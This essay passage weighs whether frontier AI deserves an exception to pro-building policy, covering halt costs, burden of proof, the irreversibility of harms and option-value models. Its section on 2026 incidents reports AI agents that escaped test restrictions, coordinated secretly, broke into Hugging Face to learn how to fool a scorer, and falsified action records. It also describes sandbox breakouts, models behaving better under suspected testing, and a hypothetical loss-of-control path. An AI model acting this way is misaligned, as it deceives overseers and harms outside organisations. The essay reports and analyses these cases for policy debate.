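Even the smallest of these is a lot of money, and the table leaves out all other countries. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a halt postpones the whole gain, when people could still use existing models during a halt to frontier development. PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026) quotes the energy writer Alex Epstein, who gives the examples of a teacher who could hand her marking over to AI and a nurse who could do the same with her forms. Both could start with the models on sale today.

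The best reasons to choose one of the smaller figures in the table come from Pethokoukis's own newsletter. In February 2026, *AI anxiety* pointed out that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and that fewer than one in five American business establishments had adopted AI. As some services get cheaper, spending also shifts towards work that is hard to automate, such as health care and education. Spectacular progress in AI may therefore bring only moderate growth. If slow adoption is what limits the gains, firms could spend a two-year halt catching up, and the halt would cost less than the table indicates. But better models might be what would lead the remaining businesses to adopt AI.

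Some advocates of delay expect it to reduce growth very little. AI 2040, a scenario that continues the widely read AI 2027, recommends a deal between the United States and China to put off superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the economy still grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 per cent a year until 2037. According to *FP! Week In Review #41*, a digest of the same newsletter, Pethokoukis does not object much to the scenario's technology, since he thinks superintelligence could arrive fairly soon, but he finds its economics absurd. He may well be right, but then nobody can count growth on that scale as a loss from delay either.

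Suppose that better AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year. A two-year halt would then result in two million more deaths, and the supporters of building first are right that hardly anyone would notice, because no death certificate would list the halt as the cause. But with eight billion people alive, a halt that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 4,000 would save the same number of lives on average. Even if AI would prevent every death in the world, about 60 million a year, a two-year halt would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1.5 percentage points.

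This comparison counts only people alive now, treats all deaths alike and ignores other dangers to humanity that AI might reduce. Still, it shows what someone would have to believe about the risk to favour or oppose a halt. If the risk is 10 per cent and two years of research would cut it by a tenth, the halt saves 80 million lives on average, far more than the two million lost to the delay. If the risk is one in a billion, the halt causes two million deaths and prevents almost none. The deaths from delay show that waiting does harm, but they can't show that waiting is wrong without an estimate of how much danger it would remove.

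### Innocent until proven guilty

Adam Thierer, a longtime advocate of what he calls permissionless innovation, is more concerned with who bears the burden of proof. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) contrasts two starting points for the law. The first is the precautionary principle, which holds that protective measures should not wait for proof of harm. Thierer thinks that in practice this treats an invention as guilty until its creators prove it harmless. He prefers the second, which presumes an invention innocent unless critics prove otherwise. Their case must count the benefits a restriction would forgo and can't rest on an imagined harm alone.

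Thierer's main reason is that people learn by trying things and failing. Engineers find out what is wrong with a design when it breaks, and then they fix it. A law that forbids them to try a design also keeps them from discovering its flaws. He adds that precaution can miss real dangers, because officials write rules against the harms they anticipate and experience reveals others. He would rather rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law after something has gone wrong. He insists that his approach isn't anarchy, and he wants courts and agencies to keep an important role.

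Thierer himself would allow the most extreme precautionary controls where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, or where it directly threatens life and limb. He says autonomous weapons qualify, and perhaps some police profiling software. He also accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technology. He therefore agrees that the presumption in favour of building can lapse, but whether frontier AI belongs among the exceptions remains in dispute.

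His wording leaves this open. He joins the items with "or", and if any one of them is enough, a technology that might cause human extinction surely qualifies. If the harm must also be highly probable, only people who consider the danger high will think frontier AI qualifies. Thierer says the catastrophic consequences of unrestricted use of autonomous weapons are abundantly clear, which suggests he wants strong evidence. He also says the vast majority of AI applications are nothing like a hand grenade. A supporter of the exception can agree, because it covers only a handful of models.

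The obvious reply to the argument from learning is that learning from a mistake requires survivors. Thierer quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who described mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". Her description fits a bad bridge design much better than it fits extinction. Lawsuits have the same limitation, since they need a surviving plaintiff and a defendant who can pay.

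Thierer could answer that small failures usually come before large ones, so a halt would deprive us of the warnings we need. If AI systems fail in small ways first, and people notice, that is a strong reason to keep experimenting with weaker models. But Scott Alexander worried that a faulty AI might behave well until it could do the most damage. In that case, a long run of successful trials would be poor evidence of safety.

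Thierer asks critics to prove their case with proper risk analysis, which is difficult in practice because the companies have the models, the test results and most of the people who understand them. If a company withholds what critics need for that analysis, they could fail to prove their case even when they are right. Someone who accepts Thierer's presumption therefore has a reason to support mandatory disclosure.

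By September 2026 Thierer was also talking about China. He told PJ Media that technology had benefited humanity, and that if America got its AI policy wrong, China was waiting with systems that would carry its own values of censorship, surveillance and control. The PJ Media columnist concedes that AI might kill us all, though he says specialists think it unlikely. One can accept the danger and still make the point about China, because if America stops and China doesn't, the world gets the dangerous technology anyway. This is a good objection to a halt by one country. Miotti's treaty and the deal in AI 2040 are attempts to get round it, and their chances of success depend on diplomacy.

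In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, Pethokoukis (2026) puts the burden on those who want AI development to require permission. He addresses his readers as fellow supporters of growth, progress and abundance, and warns them that an AI safety establishment wants to decide who may cross the frontier. He says that ordinary people object to data centres because of power, land and water, while professional activists see them as a convenient way to attack material progress. He claims that the interests that once demanded social upheaval to stop climate change now present AI as the ultimate threat to humanity. Epstein draws a similar comparison with the campaign against fossil fuels.

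A poor record would be a reason to discount what these people say, but it isn't evidence about AI, and Pethokoukis himself says carbon pollution is a real problem. The comparison also fits some of the leading alarmists badly, since Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky support nuclear power and applaud London's coal-fired growth. When Pethokoukis turned to the abundance movement itself in September, he again wrote about his opponents' temperament, which isn't evidence about AI either.

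His October essay comes closer to an argument about the danger. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, the mathematician Hari Seldon predicts a series of crises, each of which looks fatal but leads towards recovery. Pethokoukis thinks America is in something like a Seldon crisis, and that the greater threat is a rash mistake made out of fear. But Seldon's followers could safely stay calm because he had worked out in advance that they would survive, and nobody has done that for superintelligence. Seldon's plan also goes wrong when a mutant appears with powers that his mathematics hadn't allowed for, which is roughly what people worried about AI fear.

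### A single dial of progress

A person could accept everything in the case for an exception and still refuse to campaign for it, because they think the distinction is too fine to maintain in politics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction very seriously, described this view in 2023. He couldn't understand why people as intelligent as Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen were making what he considered terrible arguments about AI. His theory was that they believed in a single dial of progress.

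On this theory, a society has one general level of restriction, which applies to housing, energy, medicine and AI alike. The ideal policy would loosen restrictions nearly everywhere and make a careful exception for whatever might kill everybody. But the public takes any call for restraint as opposition to progress, so restrictions tighten on everything. The resulting AI rules would favour established companies and hamper everyday uses without preventing catastrophe. Anyone who believes this should praise progress in public as loudly as possible, and leave the work on extinction risk to private efforts and quiet conversations with officials.

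This is Mowshowitz's reconstruction, and it fits Cowen better than Andreessen. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups choose to be infected with Covid under controlled conditions and with isolation. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread unchecked, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". His reply is the dial theory applied to a pandemic. Cowen's best-known argument about AI is different and starts from how little anybody can foresee.

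Andreessen takes a much simpler position in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published by his investment firm, a16z. He calls developing AI a moral obligation and says that it is "far from a risk that we should fear". He treats the warnings as one more moral panic, like those over electric lighting and cars. On a literal reading, he denies the danger rather than accepting it and keeping quiet for tactical reasons. Mowshowitz's theory is hard to test against the essay, because someone following that strategy and someone who sincerely saw no danger would write much the same thing.

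According to the dial argument, AI is dangerous but no one should press for an exception, so it directly answers the case for one. Mowshowitz thinks the argument is partly true. If someone gave him the dial, he would turn it all the way up, AI included, even though he thinks AI might well kill us. He expects that a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI, and that people with a future to look forward to would be more willing to protect it.

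He would like two dials, one for AI and one for everything else. He suspects that some enthusiasts defend AI so fiercely because they have lost nearly everywhere else, and that if housing and energy were booming they could be more cautious about AI. He therefore offers a trade in which people worried about extinction would campaign for building in every other field, and the believers in the dial would stop using bad arguments to dismiss the danger.

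He also uses the pandemic as evidence against the strict version of the theory. The rules on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings became somewhat more sensible over time because some people kept insisting on the details, even though public debate had mostly become a fight between more restrictions and fewer. That improvement would have been less likely if everyone who understood the details had decided that only slogans mattered.

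Scott Wiener got both housing bills and an AI safety law through the same legislature, which is a small piece of evidence that support for building housing can coexist with AI regulation. Less encouragingly, the producer of the abundance conference worries in a Breakthrough Journal essay that the public is turning against data centres, solar farms, new housing and aluminium smelters alike. We would expect this if attitudes to AI and to other kinds of building moved together, though neighbours may simply dislike large buildings. Whether a legal exception for AI would spread to other fields is a separate question.

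Even a firm believer in the dial might do better to accept some restraint. In April 2026, *Regulate AI now*, another issue of Pethokoukis's newsletter, reported the views of Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Leicht wants AI to succeed, but he thinks that regulation is inevitable and that opposing all of it will produce worse laws later, when the public is panicking. He advises AI's supporters to accept guardrails now and help write them. After the November elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) reported that there was an appetite in Congress for heavy-handed AI regulation but that a presidential veto stood in the way. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw a chance to pass light rules that address the main concerns. If he and Leicht have read the politics correctly, refusing every exception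 could turn the dial down further than granting a narrow one.

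## Whether the harms really differ in kind

Ordinary construction can cause irreversible harm, although supporters of the exception describe its harms as local, well understood and reversible. Builders have destroyed archaeological sites in the San Pedro Valley and a good deal else.

### What ordinary building has destroyed

During the twentieth century, engineers dammed most of the Coosa River in Alabama and wiped out about thirty species of freshwater snail that had lived in its shoals. Nobody can bring those species back. A flooded valley can partly recover over decades, though any ruins that water and silt destroyed are gone. In 1963 Glen Canyon Dam began to fill Lake Powell, on the border of Utah and Arizona, flooding some of the most admired canyon country in America. Drought has since lowered the reservoir, and streams and trees have returned to some of the side canyons.

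Neighbourhoods recover less well. The federal government estimates that highway building displaced more than a million Americans between 1957 and 1977, many of them from Black neighbourhoods near city centres. Rochester, New York, has filled in part of its sunken inner ring road and built housing on top, but removing a highway doesn't bring back the people who lived there, or their shops and churches. Anger about such clearances helped create many of the veto points that supporters of building first now want to remove.

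Pollution from ordinary projects also kills people. The New Republic cites Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI started running a data centre without going through the permitting process and polluted a district whose air was already bad. The magazine puts the extra public health costs of data-centre expansion at tens of billions of dollars a year, and concludes that the bottlenecks abundance writers complain about are necessary and sometimes too weak. If a data centre switches off its gas turbines, the air soon clears and the city as a whole recovers, but any deaths the pollution caused are irreversible.

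Part of every tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and warms the whole planet, so a coal plant does harm that is global and, on any timescale a government plans for, irreversible. But people who block a clean power project can cause the same harm. If the 3,650 megawatts of wind turbines at the end of the SunZia line run at 35 per cent of their capacity on average, they generate about 11.2 million megawatt-hours a year. If that power replaces gas, which emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it avoids about 4.5 million tonnes of emissions a year. At that rate, the eleven years of delay that Senator Heinrich considers avoidable added about 49 million tonnes.

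That estimate is on the high side, since nobody would have built such a large wind farm so cheaply in 2015. Even 49 million tonnes is only about half a day of global emissions. The harm is still permanent, and no impact statement includes it. Similarly, Yglesias argues on Slow Boring that emissions and pollution would have been dramatically lower if other countries had built nuclear reactors on France's scale from the 1970s onward.

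The harms of construction therefore differ from those of AI only in degree when it comes to reversibility, and the harms of carbon emissions hardly differ at all. The claims about the size of the harms and how well we understand them hold up better. A dam can flood one valley and a highway can clear the neighbourhoods along its route, so planners can roughly estimate the worst case before they start. Climate change as a whole has no obvious limit, but each project adds very little to it, the damage builds up over decades, and governments can change course along the way. Supporters of the exception would have a stronger argument if they stopped calling the harms of construction reversible and said instead that any single project can do only limited damage.

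### What an AI company can take back

Most people use frontier AI as a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can watch how customers use it, refuse some requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Anthropic's two releases of November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the widely available Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and Anthropic answers those requests with older models. Organisations that want fewer restrictions can apply for access to Mythos.

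This control has already been useful. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. But closing an account or withdrawing a hosted model prevents only further harm and doesn't undo harm already done, because a scientist who learned something useful from Claude still knows it.

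### What nobody can take back

Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can then remove the safeguards, and that the developer can't easily see what they are doing. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". A developer that regrets publishing the weights can't delete the copies other people have made.

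The Chinese company Moonshot says its most powerful open model, Kimi K3, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it beats some of them at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch. So the abilities that companies guard today may soon be freely available.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible but not necessarily harmful. More than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, used open models to investigate an attack on its servers because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack. Defenders can also repair the software flaws that attackers exploit. An engineer at Mozilla told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser.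 A published model that finds bugs therefore becomes less dangerous as people fix the bugs it can find. Biology offers no comparably quick repair, because even a fast vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach everyone.

A thief who copies a closed model's weights escapes oversight just as someone who downloads an open model does, and the developer might not find out. The companies are acting as though theft is a real danger. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights by training another model on its answers.

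A pathogen that spreads from person to person makes copies of itself, so whoever releases it loses control of it at once. AI could supply expertise that an attacker lacks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks more generally whether science will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap procedure that a small group with ordinary training could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that people will eventually discover some, and that superintelligence would speed this up even if it obeyed its users perfectly.

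He also explains why such a danger is hard to prove in advance. If a person can describe the route to catastrophe, finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence. A convincing argument may lead people to prevent the disaster, and then nobody learns whether the argument was right. People who know of a plausible method have good reason not to publish it. These difficulties matter to anyone who, like Adam Thierer, wants critics to prove their case first. They also make the danger easy to exaggerate, because a false alarm is just as hard to check.

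Developers publish some evidence. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1. It does not treat the model as having reached CB-2, because the model's failures limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

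The same judgment applies to Mythos 5.2, though the margin appears to be shrinking. In one test, expert teams used the model on difficult biological problems. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have reached it.

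Anthropic says it saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive hacking capabilities. Mythos 5.2 is better at finding weaknesses. It found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 flaws that were already public, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

Permanently losing control of AI would be the most extreme of these harms and is the least familiar. An AI system might keep a hidden copy of itself running inside the company that built it, interfere with the software meant to detect it, and influence how the company trained later models. Meanwhile the company, and eventually governments, would hand more of their work to those models. By the time people noticed, they might be unable to switch the systems off or too dependent on them to try.

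Nobody has observed anything close to this whole sequence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. For threats that arise from its own use of its models and from the kinds of misbehaviour it thinks it understands best, the company judges catastrophic harm of both sorts "likely to be mitigated". The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

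It is also unclear how much AI already speeds up the development of its successors. In September Anthropic said its measurements didn't show a sustained doubling of its pace of development. Mowshowitz points out that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, but he thinks it leaves Anthropic with no good reason to be confident that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold.

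### The break-ins of 2026

The best evidence about control comes from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out their own steps towards a goal, and OpenAI had turned down their usual safeguards for the test. It had also tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

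OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and had already worked out how to produce the right answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Hugging Face's own investigators had thought the agents wanted the solutions.

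The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from what they published. Their main findings are still more worrying than the usual picture of a single program escaping a test, because the agents divided up the work and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The falsification was small in scale and, as far as the researchers could tell, meant to deceive the scorer rather than people.

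Anthropic then looked for similar cases of its own. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. These accidents also happened during security tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* adds that in some of the year's incidents, people had mistakenly left an internet connection open while telling the models that they were in a simulation. A model in that position may do real damage without intending to escape.

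In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties, according to Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, of which it had made 27 public. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean it successfully attacked anyone.

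Every incident found so far either ended on its own or was stopped by people. Organisations know how to repair most of the harm the companies have described, by changing passwords and rebuilding servers, but nobody can make private data secret again once a stranger has copied it.

### Lesson or warning

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argues that we should even welcome such accidents, because a relatively minor one can prepare people for deliberate attacks. Its example is the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student released a program to measure the size of the early internet, and a mistake in his code caused it to disable about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who happened to know one another improvised a defence overnight. Within weeks the American authorities announced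 a permanent emergency response team, and over the following fifteen years specialists built an international network of such teams.

Events in 2026 provide similar evidence of learning. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that American banks have restricted what their agents can reach and how long they can run, and are preparing to keep working if they have to shut an agent down. OpenAI has tightened its controls and increased its monitoring. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the July activity as unsafe, which suggests the company already had part of the remedy.

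Anthropic has the most striking figures. It put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, or sandbox, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Help Net Security reports how often each model used passwords or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

People who trust trial and error would predict this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise the point in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want the main answer to catastrophic risk to be resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from damage, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse.

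Some of the fall in these numbers, however, may be due to the models behaving better when they think they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

People who read the incidents as a warning point out that nobody can learn from an accident they haven't noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July didn't realise what it meant. The attack on Hugging Face slackened on 12 July, mostly because many of the agents' runs had ended and the agents weren't finding what they were looking for. OpenAI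 didn't connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July, and in the meantime they had gained full control of one of its research clusters.

California's complaint describes another escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company allegedly detected the behaviour within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until people stepped in. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

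Amodei warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Even that loss would be recoverable. After this summer, it is also easy to suspect rogue agents whenever something fails. When failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the Homeland Security Secretary relayed a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The explanations so far are a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

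A long list of contained accidents is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose OpenAI did lose control of its agents 80 times, with a 3.7 per cent chance each time that nobody would be able to stop them. The company would still get through all 80 episodes safely about one time in twenty (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). The record therefore can't rule out a risk of that size, and the risk could rise as models improve. The list also omits any escape that nobody has detected.

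FAI narrows the disagreement by conceding that accidents, which it considers valuable when they are "legible", are less likely to be legible once agents start falsifying their records. It also concedes that we have far less time than the fifteen years it took to build on the lessons of the Morris worm. FAI takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some complex technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. Perrow thought society might have to redesign or abandon these technologies, while FAI thinks society can often decide to live with the accidents.

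Whether AI's harms differ in kind from familiar ones depends on the harm. The accidents in the summer of 2026 are good evidence that companies can learn from break-ins, which leave traces and have remedies. They provide little evidence about engineered pathogens, because they didn't involve any. The evidence on loss of control is mixed. The agents cooperated and deceived more than most people expected, but they were trying to pass a test and didn't make much effort to hide from people. So far AI's harms have resembled familiar ones more than the catastrophes that would justify an exception, and the case for an exception rests on what more capable systems could do.

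The last row of the table is therefore a forecast, while the others describe harms that people have seen:

| | Reversibility | Reach | How well people understand the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | High, except for lost parks and historic sites | Local | Well |
| Transmission lines | Medium: engineers can move a line but can't restore a site, and blocking one adds lasting carbon emissions | Local if built; slightly global if blocked | Well |
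| Data centres | Medium: operators can cut pollution, but deaths and carbon emissions are permanent | Local for dirty air; global for carbon | Fairly well |
| Today's AI products | High for hosted models; low for published weights | Often international, but limited in size | Partly: developers have found some incidents weeks late |
| Future frontier systems | Possibly none, after a pandemic or a lasting loss of control | Possibly everyone | Poorly |

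## What irreversibility justifies

If a technology might do permanent damage, and nobody yet knows whether it will, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, established the idea. It is the most carefully worked-out argument for treating irreversible harms differently from others, but it depends on a condition that is easy to forget.

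### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher considered a piece of wilderness that a planner could develop now or later but could never restore. The planner doesn't yet know how much people will come to value it as wilderness, but will know more in the next period. A planner who compares only developing now with never developing overlooks the option of waiting to learn more before deciding. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the planner should count the loss of that option against developing now. Their result holds even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes and isn't averse to risk. Henry independently reached a similar result, showing that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average, and then plans as if the future were certain, will choose the irreversible course too often.

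An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Building a new technology brings a gain of 10 at once. Later the technology proves good, with a probability of 80 per cent, and brings another 50, or it proves harmful, with a probability of 20 per cent, and costs 100. If nobody can undo the harm, building now is worth, on average,

10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30.

Despite this apparent reason to build, waiting is better if we will learn in the meantime whether the technology is good. We give up the immediate 10 but avoid an expected loss of 20, because we build later only if the technology is good. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 50 = 40.

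Now suppose we could undo the harm for 5. Building now would be worth 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 5 = 49, and there would be no reason to wait.

In the last case the harm is again irreversible, but we can learn the truth only if someone builds the technology. We learn nothing by waiting, and we lose the 10. Building later is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 30 for building now.

| | Build now | Wait |
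|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm; the truth emerges while we wait | 30 | 40 |
| Harm we can undo for 5; the truth emerges while we wait | 49 | 40 |
| Irreversible harm; the truth emerges only by building | 30 | 20 |

Irreversibility favours delay only when delay brings knowledge. Waiting is a mistake in the bottom row, even though the harm there is as permanent as in the top row.

Let *p* be the probability of the harm. In the first case, building now is worth 10 + 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, and waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 10 = 100*p*, so waiting is better when *p* is above 10 per cent. The 50 doesn't affect this threshold, because if the technology is good we get the 50 either way. People who want to hurry because they expect AI to cure most diseases therefore also have to show that waiting would lose some of the cures.

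Waiting seldom guarantees an answer. If it reveals the truth with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves us to decide without knowing it, its expected value is 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*). That exceeds 30 only when *q* is more than a half, so with these numbers we should wait only if we are more likely than not to learn the truth.

### Sunstein's rule for regulators

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, turned option value into a rule. He is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle in its stronger forms, but in "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006) he defended a narrower version, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators don't know how likely or how serious an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay extra to keep the option of preventing it until they know more. (A companion rule, the Catastrophic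 Harm Precautionary Principle, concerns the size of a harm.)

The rule justifies giving up immediate benefit for information, but only as much as the information is worth. In the example, learning the truth before deciding avoids an expected loss of 20, so a regulator should be willing to give up to 20 of immediate benefit to learn it.

Sunstein also distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible". Economists use it for decisions that close off later choices, while other people often use it for losses that money can't make up for, such as the loss of a species or a sacred place. The second meaning is a reason to count the harm as very large, whether or not anybody learns anything by waiting. The dispute over SunZia and the San Pedro Valley involves both. Option value supports surveying the ground before construction. Once archaeologists have done the survey, another year of waiting reveals little,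 and anyone who still wants to stop the transmission line must argue that the site is worth more than the electricity.

### Learning from time or from use

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in "Regulating Transformative Technologies", first circulated in 2023. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and the damage is proportional to the productivity gains. A sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

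On these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as people become more confident that it is safe. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A uniform rule for every sector helps but generally doesn't solve the problem. A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the possible damage grows along with the gains.

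Joshua Gans replied with a different assumption about how society learns. In "How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption" (2024), regulators find out which harms matter by watching people use AI in the real world. They therefore learn little by waiting, and it is generally better to adopt AI faster, so that the harms come to light sooner and regulators can respond. The case for speed is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, draws the same contrast between the two papers in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

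The top and bottom rows of the table summarize the disagreement, but the table leaves out a compromise, which is to try the technology on a small scale. Suppose we can learn the truth only by using the technology, but a trial at one-tenth of the full size would reveal it. The trial brings 1 at once and risks a loss of 10 instead of 100. If it goes well, we build the rest and get the full 50. On average that is worth 1 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 39, which is almost as good as learning the truth without any loss.

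The trial is a good idea only if its small size limits the harm it can do. If it could set off the whole loss of 100, it would be worth 1 + 40 − 20 = 21, which is less than the 30 from building at full size straight away. A bank that tries an AI lending tool in one branch can do only limited harm. A company that publishes the weights of a model able to help someone make a pathogen risks the whole loss, because one determined user is enough to cause it. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that damage grows with adoption and Gans's hope that regulators can react in time both fit the bank far better than the pathogen.

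### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers what happens if people can use the time to make AI safer. In the paper's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. The regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control, below a ceiling at all times. It also promises that no new level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

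Gan distinguishes two dangers. Running a model is dangerous for as long as it runs, and each step to a stronger model is dangerous however quickly the company takes it. Slowing down leaves the second danger unchanged and adds to the first, since the company spends more months at each stage. Slower development therefore helps only if safety researchers use the extra months well. Nobody knows how productive their research is, and the regulator has to make its promises before finding out.

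Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. At full speed, 18 months pass between an AI that fully automates software engineering and an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan caps the risk at a little under 5 per cent a month. Without any safety research, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If safety research gets all the computing power and is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17.2 months.

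The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. Whatever the schedule, the regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes.

Gan also describes a schedule that works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. The company spends its first year entirely on safety and then follows its original development plan a year late. Since its computing power quadruples in that year, it can keep to the old pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety research. At 69 per cent productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, 7.5 months of preparation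 are enough and customers lose about 4 per cent.

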